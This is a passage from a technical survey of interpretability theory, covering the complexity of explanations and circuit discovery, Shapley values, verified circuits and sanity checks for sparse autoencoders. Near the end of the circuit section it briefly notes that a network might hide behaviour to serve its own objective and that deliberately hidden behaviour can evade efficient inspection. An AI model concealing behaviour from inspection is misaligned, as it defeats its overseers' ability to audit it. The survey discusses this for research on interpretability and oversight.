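They also found two ways to recover it. One is to build the model so that the interacting variables fall into small, separate groups. The other is to use a stricter definition of a sufficient reason, under which the output must stay the same even if the small networks receive different values for the same free variable. This definition can exclude a valid reason. Suppose two networks share one free variable, and their outputs are −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so the decision doesn't change. But if the first network receives 0 and the second receives 1, the sum is −4, so the reason fails the stricter definition.

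On nine tabular datasets, the method for separate groups gave smaller explanations on average than two standard methods that remove variables one at a time. For a German credit dataset, its explanations contained 31% of the variables, compared with 66% and 55% for the standard methods. Each explanation took about three and a half minutes to compute, and the guarantee covered only small changes to the input. The method is useful to a bank that can choose its model's structure, but it doesn't help explain an existing network without that structure.

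Another possible concession is to let a sufficient reason fail occasionally, say on 5% of completions. But then fixing an extra variable can make a reason worse. Suppose a model outputs 1 unless x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and we want to explain its output on the input (1, 1). Three-quarters of all inputs give 1, but only half do once x₁ is fixed at 1. An algorithm that removes variables one at a time can therefore stop too early, even when removing two together would have worked.

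Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report that finding such a reason, with no unnecessary variables, is intractable even for decision trees. For neural networks, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a reason within any fixed multiple of the smallest size, unless P = NP. Finding a reason is easier for a model's behaviour averaged over a fixed dataset. Fixing another variable never lowers the average, so removing variables one at a time leaves a set with no unnecessary ones, even for neural networks. But that set describes the model's overall behaviour and may not explain the one decision a rejected applicant wants to understand.

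### When Shapley values are tractable

Many users want a score for each variable instead of a set. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a result among the players who produced it. SHAP, a popular explanation method, applies them to input variables. The score of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other variables, and v(S) is the model's average output when the variables in S keep their present values and the rest vary at random. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the variables in S come before i in a random ordering. The score is therefore the average effect of fixing variable i, over all the orders in which one could fix the variables.

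For the rule (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with 0 and 1 equally likely, the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24. They add up to 3/8, which is the output (1) minus its average over all inputs (5/8).

The sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, but Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that exact scores take polynomial time for linear models, decision trees and tree ensembles, and that the work divides efficiently among many processors. The ensemble result holds when the model's output is the sum of the trees' outputs, because each feature's score is then the sum of its scores for the individual trees. Bassan and colleagues showed that the problem is #P-hard if the trees instead vote on a yes-or-no answer. Applying a threshold to the output of a single linear model also makes the problem #P-hard.

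Exact Shapley values are intractable to compute for neural networks in general. Marzouk and colleagues studied what makes the problem hard in binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. It is hard even with one hidden layer, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of neurons per layer is fixed, however many layers there are. Their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with that number, so it is impractical for language models, whose layers have thousands of neurons. People usually estimate Shapley values from samples instead.

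### An impossibility theorem for attribution

Even with exact scores, users might not learn what they want to know. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval. A hospital may ask whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in the X-ray. Both questions concern how a small change in one variable from its present value affects the model's output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that score each variable by comparing an input with a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. It considers those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single variables, each variable's score depends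 only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

The theorem assumes that the variable can take a range of values around its current one, and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

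Suppose a user reads the score and decides whether the output rises or falls with the variable. Let p be the user's guaranteed rate of correct answers on any rising model, and q the same rate for falling models. Then p + q can't exceed 1. A user who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets p = q = 1/2, which already reaches that limit.

Three models with one variable show why. Let the input be 0 and the baseline 2. The first model rises from 0 to 1 as the variable goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at 2. The second is the negative of the first, and the third is always 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(0) − f(2), which is 0 for all three, although near the input the first rises, the second falls and the third is flat. Changing a model's value at 2 could produce any other score without affecting its behaviour near 0. Linearity extends the argument to models with many variables, because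 such a model may depend on only one of them.

A worst-case theorem like this could be irrelevant to trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the network's behavior near the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the images.

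Repeatedly querying the model is more reliable because it tests the behaviour directly. To find out whether a variable matters, the user repeatedly changes it at random within the chosen range and observes the output. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, any sizeable effect must extend over a minimum share of the range. If that share is 40%, the chance that five random tries all miss it is less than 8%. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of variables that change together, so the method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for an open-ended search.

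The theorem does not cover every use of attribution. For a linear model, the scores show how the output responds to each variable. Stronger assumptions about the data or the training process might make SHAP reliable for some networks, though users would have to justify them. The plain gradient, which is not a complete method, correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. The theorem also does not apply when someone combines the scores with other evidence, for example by using them to choose which variables to test with direct queries.

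## The computational cost of finding circuits

Theorists have recently applied the same kind of analysis to circuits. A network of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets that could be circuits, but a large number of candidates does not by itself make a search hard. Adolfi and colleagues give the example of connecting a set of points with lines of the shortest total length, which simple algorithms can do quickly even though there are exponentially many ways to connect the points. They showed that most of the questions they studied about circuits almost certainly have no similarly fast algorithm.

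### A template for circuit questions

Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, networks that consist only of layers of neurons. In their definition, a circuit is a set of neurons with all the connections among them, and running it means deleting every other neuron. They produce their queries by filling in a template, which for sufficient circuits amounts to this:

*Given a network M [and an input x] [and a size limit u], find a [minimal] circuit C [of at most u neurons] such that C(x) = M(x) [for every x], or report that none exists.*

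Answering the bounded local sufficient circuit query means finding a circuit, within a given size limit, that produces the same output as a given network on one given input. Without the limit, the whole network would be a correct but useless answer. Other versions require the smallest such circuit, or a minimal one, meaning that no smaller part of it would produce that output.

A local query covers only the inputs the investigator supplies, while a global query covers every possible input. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) illustrates the difference using parts of an input rather than parts of a network. It describes a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine the classifier's prediction on all 510 distinct images in a test set, but fifteen were needed for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. Someone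 who had only the test set would have wrongly dismissed four blocks as unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think a similar gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on one dataset but fails on other inputs.

### Why small circuits are hard to find

The proof for the bounded local query uses the earlier problem of finding Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To look for three such users, it builds a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each user, a neuron for each friendship and one output neuron. When the input is 1, every user neuron is 1. The neuron for a friendship between users a and b computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if both user neurons are present and 0 if either is missing. The output is "yes" if at least three friendship neurons are active.

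The query is now whether a circuit of at most eight neurons can still output "yes". Such a circuit needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three friendship neurons, which leaves room for at most three users. Three friendships among three people mean that they are all friends, so the circuit exists exactly when the trio does. For a group of 300, the limit is 45,152 neurons: 300 users, 44,850 friendships, the input and the output. A fast method for finding small circuits would solve the Facebook problem quickly, so the query is NP-hard.

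Adolfi and colleagues proved similar results for other queries:

| Query | What it asks | Supplied inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Which few neurons give the network's output by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation | Which few neurons change the output when removed? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | Which few neurons, set to their values on another input, produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
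| Necessary circuit | Which few neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

The necessary circuit would be especially useful for removing a dangerous capability. Every circuit that can produce the behaviour uses at least one neuron from the necessary circuit, so deleting all of those neurons would leave no such circuit intact. The robustness query would instead help check that a behaviour would persist, for example that a model would keep refusing a request if part of it failed.

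The difference between the last two columns matters in practice because an NP-complete query can be translated efficiently into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions. Engineers have spent decades improving programs that solve these problems. Under standard assumptions, the global sufficient circuit query cannot be translated efficiently in this way, because confirming that a circuit is correct means ruling out a failure on every input.

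Counting sufficient circuits is also hard. An investigator who knew that a network contained very many of them could reasonably expect a rough search to find one, but there is no efficient general way to check whether it does contain that many.

### Why shallow networks do not help

An NP-hard problem's long running time may come from one quantity that is small in practice. Parameterised complexity studies this possibility. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the input, k is the quantity of interest and c doesn't depend on k. The function f may grow exponentially, but the algorithm can still be fast when k is small.

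The museum problem from the previous section is an example, with k as the number of cameras. A corridor without a camera needs one at either of its two ends, so an algorithm can pick any such corridor, try each end, and repeat. Each choice uses up a camera, so ten cameras lead to at most 1,024 combinations, however large the museum is.

Nobody knows a comparable method for the Facebook problem. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten among 1,000 users. Some methods are faster than checking every group, but the exponent in their running time still grows with the size of the group. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as this one in the parameterised sense. Theorists conjecture that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

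The network in the proof above always has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no connection weight larger than 1. The size of the circuit and the largest bias depend only on the size of the group. The bounded sufficient circuit query is therefore W[1]-hard even when all of these quantities are small at the same time. Limiting the number of layers doesn't make the problem easy, because the difficulty lies in choosing the right neurons, and a single layer can have very many. Adolfi and colleagues also found that the smallest sufficient reason for a decision is hard to find in a network with only one hidden layer.

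Looking only for very small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty. For any fixed circuit size, checking every set of neurons of that size takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the circuit's size. In a network of n neurons, an exhaustive search for a 50-neuron circuit takes roughly n⁵⁰ steps.

Limiting both depth and width makes the query fixed-parameter tractable, but only because it limits the total number of neurons. The algorithm tries every subset of neurons, so each extra neuron can double the work. The robustness query has a more useful parameter, the number of neurons being tested. An investigator who thinks that 20 particular neurons back one another up can test every combination of them on a given input in about a million runs of the network.

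### What the approximation results exclude

Many investigators would settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest, or for a method that nearly always works. For the sufficient circuit, ablation, patching and necessary circuit queries, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out polynomial-time methods with any of five guarantees, assuming P ≠ NP or similar conjectures:

| Guarantee | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Additive | The circuit is never more than a fixed number of neurons, say ten, above the smallest size |
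| Approximation scheme | The user can choose any percentage, and the circuit exceeds the smallest size by no more than that |
| Few errors | The method is always fast and fails on only a small number of networks of each size |
| Probably correct | The method is always fast and makes random choices that give the right answer with high probability on every network |
| Probably fast | The method is always correct and fast with high probability |

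These exclusions are narrower than they may look. Ruling out an approximation scheme leaves open the possibility of a method that always finds a sufficient circuit at most twice the smallest size. The result on few errors concerns the number of failures, not their share. Because the number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, a method could fail on only one in a million and still make far too many errors to meet the guarantee, though most researchers would welcome such a method.

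### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers often describe a circuit as minimal, but the word has several meanings, and some kinds of minimal circuit are much cheaper to find than others. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six nodes compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂,

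where ⊕ is XOR. The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Equal nodes cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0. What remains is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if the XOR of its nodes equals x₂ on all four inputs.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example | Faithfulness checks, for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one known component is essential | All six nodes | About log₂ n |
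| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | At most about n²/2 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | n, if adding components never breaks a circuit |
| Smallest | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ | Up to 2ⁿ |

The full set of six nodes is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ makes the output always 0, but it isn't locally minimal because removing v₆ has no effect. Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal. Removing any single node from the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not. The pair v₂, v₄ computes x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂, which neither node can do alone, but the pair is twice the size of the smallest circuit.

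Adolfi and colleagues devised the quick search for a quasi-minimal circuit. It puts the components in some order and considers deleting the first one, the first two, and so on. The full network is faithful and the empty one is not, so at some point deleting one more component must break faithfulness. A binary search finds such a point by repeatedly halving the range. With the order v₆, v₅, v₄, v₃, v₂, v₁, it first deletes three nodes and finds that the remaining circuit, v₁, v₂, v₃, is still faithful. It then deletes v₃ as well, which fails, so it returns v₁, v₂, v₃ after two checks. With the opposite order, it returns all six nodes.

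The search for a locally minimal circuit is greedy. It goes through the components, deletes each one it can without breaking the circuit, and repeats until a full pass deletes nothing. A single pass takes n checks. In the example, the search can delete only v₆, whatever order it checks the nodes in, so it always stops at five nodes even though a single node would be enough.

A single greedy pass is guaranteed to end at a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. XOR violates monotonicity because v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether there is an efficient way to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size without monotonicity.

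For 72 components, the binary search needs at most seven checks, a single greedy pass needs 72, and repeated passes need at most 2,628. An exhaustive search for the smallest circuit has about 4.7 × 10²¹ subsets to try. Checking a circuit on one given input takes a single run, so quasi-minimal and locally minimal circuits are easy to find for that input, but checking a circuit on every input can be intractable.

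Adolfi and colleagues use this analysis to explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. One widely used algorithm goes through components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal has little effect on behaviour. Since it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard queries in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These share some useful properties with minimal circuits, which may be why the algorithm often gives interesting results. But they can also contain many superfluous components and fail on new inputs, both of which researchers have reported.

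### From worst cases to trained networks

Most of these results assume P ≠ NP, a conjecture that was still unproved in late November 2026. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project in which AI agents are working on the question, and finds no sign in the project's output that an answer is closer. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports speculation about unpublished discoveries but treats the question as unsolved. The W[1] results need a stronger assumption, which would remain unproved even if someone proved P ≠ NP.

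A more serious objection is that the theorems concern worst cases. Programs for satisfiability routinely solve large practical problems even though satisfiability is NP-complete. Finding circuits in trained networks might also be easier than the worst case, for instance if the networks are redundant and contain many sufficient circuits.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about trained networks to justify a narrower analysis. A worst-case result shows which queries can be solved without assuming anything about a network's structure, and they argue that anyone who thinks real networks are easier should identify the structure that makes them so. They add that the evidence so far is against such structure, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They also note that if redundancy makes many circuits easy to find, those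 circuits may be competing explanations of the same behaviour.

The first part of this reply is convincing, but the appeal to experiments is weaker. A poor method can return a poor circuit even when the problem is easy. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a common way of measuring faithfulness greatly exaggerates it, a flaw unrelated to computational complexity. Nobody seems to have shown that the networks on which circuit discovery fails are computationally hard cases.

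The theorems require a circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly, while researchers usually accept a small change. Adolfi and colleagues leave that kind of approximation for future work. Their results apply to the search for neuron-level circuits in transformers, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The proofs don't directly cover the many studies that treat attention heads and whole MLPs as units and so have far fewer components to search.

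A complete satisfiability solver either returns a correct answer or runs out of time, so the user knows when it has failed. A greedy search always returns something, so it can fail without the user knowing. In the XOR example, it returns a five-node circuit that passes every test of faithfulness, even though a single node would have been enough. For many purposes this hardly matters, since an engineer can work with a circuit that is larger than necessary. It matters more if someone concludes from a failed search that no small set of neurons can switch off a model's refusals.

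Worst cases also matter more when hiding something would serve the network's developer or the network's own objective. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient inspection can find certain kinds of deliberately hidden behaviour.

### Easier queries and verified circuits

Some queries are tractable because their requirements are weaker. Besides a method for quasi-minimal circuits, Adolfi and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for quasi-minimal patching. It returns a set of neurons that produces the target output on every supplied input, and identifies one neuron in the set that is essential for this. They also show that it is easy to find neurons that are active above a threshold on every input in one list and below it on every input in another, because each neuron can be checked separately. These are sometimes called "grandmother neurons", after the idea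 that a brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother.

Knowing a model's structure can also reduce the computation needed. Simas could cover all 4.3 billion images because the digit classifier was a decision tree, whose leaves divide the possible images into groups that each receive a single prediction. Comparing the groups takes far less work than comparing individual images.

Hadad and colleagues attempt something harder, which is to prove that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of inputs. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The proof covers every image within a small distance of a few samples, including images nobody has tested. They ran a single greedy pass in two ways, once testing the circuits only on the samples and once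 requiring a proof at every deletion:

| Task | Components in network | Size of tested circuit | Tested circuits that proved robust | Size of verified circuit | Average time to find verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
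| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The components were neurons in the digit network. In the other networks they were filters, each of which detects one pattern across a whole image. Ordinary testing took less than a second per circuit, but more than half of the circuits it produced in each network failed the later check, which allowed only small changes to the images. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but those for aircraft taxiing kept 85% of the network and those for digits kept about half.

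Hadad and colleagues also verified that circuits kept working when the components outside them changed. A circuit that works when those components are set to zero may fail when they take their average values. Under this stricter test, the circuits for everyday objects contained about 66 of the 72 filters and took an hour and a half each to find.

Combining the two guarantees can restore monotonicity. If a circuit works for every allowed value of the components outside it, it should still work when one of those components joins the circuit and takes its true value, since that value was already allowed. For the proof to hold, the allowed values must include every mixture of activations from different inputs. Under that condition, a single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit.

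Monotonicity also makes it easier to look for the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose loss breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding it is NP-complete, but existing solvers often succeed. If the investigator knows only some blocking sets, the solver's answer still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues used blocking sets of up to three neurons in the digit network, and some of their greedy circuits matched the limit exactly. In those cases they could be sure that no smaller circuit existed, which they could not have established with an ordinary heuristic.

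The main obstacle is scale. Verification is itself NP-hard for ReLU networks, and Hadad and colleagues limited each query to 45 seconds of search. Modern verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge.

### Certified stability

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, which is practical for larger models. A circuit usually depends on the examples the investigator chose to represent a behaviour, and replacing a few of them can change the circuit. The method deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs any existing discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times. A component is in the certified circuit if more than a threshold fraction of the runs include it, and out if more than that fraction exclude it. Otherwise it stays unclassified.

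With high confidence, these decisions stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the original dataset, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, r is 5. The guarantee depends on deleting most of the data in each run, since with p at 0.5 the formula gives zero for every threshold.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image networks and on GPT-2 Small. In one image network, the circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons for features such as teeth and left out unstable neurons that responded to birds. On unfamiliar kinds of images, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones. In GPT-2 Small, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy.

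The certificate covers only the circuit's stability, not whether the circuit is faithful or minimal. A discovery algorithm that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would receive a perfect certificate. The accuracy results suggest that this didn't happen, but they are experimental evidence and not certified. The method is best seen as a more rigorous form of the advice from Bayat Makou and colleagues to repeat a search and keep what recurs.

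### Training networks to be sparse

Developers could also train networks whose circuits are easier to find. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations can pass on their output for any token. At most 40 MLP neurons are therefore active per token, so an investigator has few candidates to consider. An earlier approach instead sets most of a network's weights to zero.

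For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95% of that probability. Some of its neurons responded to words in the prompt, others to hunger or to a named character, and the later ones promoted "eat". When Korznikov and colleagues removed the circuit from the full model, about a fifth of the original probability remained, so other neurons could partly replace it. They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 14 of them, 50 or fewer neurons met the same 95% standard, with a median of 12.

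The neurons were also easier to describe. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could identify with 87% accuracy which passages activated it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary transformer. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that the required width rises slowly as sparsity increases. When the number of active neurons is cut from 64 to 8, MLPs need to be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same accuracy. They fitted this estimate to 35 versions of one small model, and it may not hold for large ones.

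Sparse training doesn't remove the theoretical difficulty. Korznikov and colleagues found their circuits with a heuristic search, so smaller ones may exist, and each circuit explains one prediction on one prompt. Sparse training does seem to make good circuits small enough for a person to read, but only in models trained this way from the start.

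## Control tests with random networks and random features

A control test applies the same method to something that lacks what the method is meant to find. Suppose a method gives a convincing explanation for 90% of the networks that contain a certain mechanism, but also for 85% of those that don't. Getting a convincing explanation then multiplies the odds that a network contains the mechanism by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If the second figure were 5%, a convincing explanation would multiply the odds by 18.

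Interpretability researchers can easily build a control by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, which leaves a network with the same architecture that has learned nothing. Interchange interventions with unrestricted alignment maps fail this control. Sutter and colleagues got perfect results with them in untrained language models.

### Saliency maps

The approach became well known through work on saliency maps, images that mark the pixels most important to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel changes the score for the predicted class. A variant called Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each ReLU while computing the gradient, which gives cleaner maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer,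 starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after.

The gradient maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did, even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. The results for Integrated Gradients depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had become random, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the map had changed. But if positive and negative values counted as different, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

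Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that an unchanged map can be correct. If an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a good map will highlight the digit whether the network is trained or random. They designed tasks in which the correct maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, they combined photographs from two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. The earlier failure may therefore have come partly from the choice of images. But since both methods passed the new test, it gave no reason to prefer either.

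### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained top-k SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each model. The first version was the model before training. In the second, they replaced the trained weights, including the token embeddings, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings.

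They also needed a case where the method should fail, so they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. This gave the same word a different input vector each time it occurred.

For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the latent. In the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores and similar measures of reconstruction, while scores for the noise condition were close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised scores was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

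Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how many different tokens activate a latent. They used entropy, which is zero if all of a latent's activation falls on one token and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but not in the randomised ones. One latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Only trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and were still easy to describe. The average score does not show this difference because latents for a single token are the easiest to describe.

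The randomised networks were not empty, though. They still received real text, and each token still had a consistent embedding, even if it was a random one. A latent for "trainers" therefore describes something that really is in the activations. To see how a random layer preserves such structure, suppose its input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z is a sparse list of their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

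Wx = (WD)z,

which has the same sparse strengths and new directions, so an SAE may still be able to find them. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks could also make dense noise look sparser. They left open which effect explains their main result.

So the features the SAEs found were not necessarily spurious, though a high score is not evidence that the model had learned something. The control does not undermine a claim that a latent is active on the word "trainers", but the claim that the latent represents a learned concept needs other evidence.

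Heap and colleagues acknowledge an experiment on board games in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest this is because rare, recurring patterns in text tend to correspond to meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

### Random dictionaries

An alternative is to leave the network alone and randomise part of the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two kinds of control test different sources of apparent interpretability. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, together with three restricted versions:

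- With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and never changes, but training can still determine when the latent is active.
- With a frozen encoder, random directions determine which inputs activate each latent, and training can adjust only the threshold and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

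The comparison used several standard tests. Sparse probing selects the latent whose activation differs most between examples with and without a property, then measures how well that latent alone predicts the property. Random guessing scores 0.5. RAVEL, an editing test, copies selected latents from one token to another. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

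The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma, averaged over three runs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across the two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

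The interpretability result is also weaker than it looks. The score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Only the frozen-encoder version had a random encoder, and about 30% of that version's latents scored above 0.7, so random activation patterns were much harder to describe than learned ones.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma's residual stream, a random direction r is almost at right angles to any particular feature direction f. Training can turn a latent's direction from r into 0.8r + 0.6f and still keep the required cosine similarity of 0.8 with r. The new direction has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with the feature. With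 that limit, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These small drops support their view that the tests respond only weakly to how much training changes the directions.

The editing scores are harder to interpret in the other two layers tested, a later one in Gemma and one in Llama, where every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would leave all the other facts alone, so perhaps none of the SAEs could edit facts at those layers.

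Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated the activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the same number of latents. Some features were active on 6% of inputs and others on only a few in a million. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, the top-k SAE, recovered 43%.

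Almost all the recovered features were common ones, as the theory of Peng and colleagues would predict. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

When every feature was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a similar design that lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, recovered three of 3,200. Top-k's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one. The artificial data may be unusually difficult in one respect, because random directions overlap about five times as much in 100 dimensions as in Gemma's 2,304.

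### Whether SAE benchmarks are reliable

A small gap between trained and random SAEs could mean that the SAEs have learned little or that the tests are poor. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs:

| Test | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents predict labelled properties, on 5 datasets | Tracks true quality, but noisy with a single latent |
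| sae-probes | The same, on 113 datasets | Most reliable of the six |
| Automated interpretability | How well descriptions predict when latents are active | Repeatable, but could not separate similar SAEs |
| RAVEL | Whether edits change one fact and leave others alone | Overall score repeatable; no check against known features |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing latents for one class harms that class's probe more than others | Failed |
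| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents for an irrelevant property makes a biased probe less biased | Failed |

Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Scores for sparse probing with five latents varied by about 0.3% of their average. Scores for targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents removed varied by 23% of their average, which was 0.094. Two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 on this second test before a single run of each could reliably separate them.

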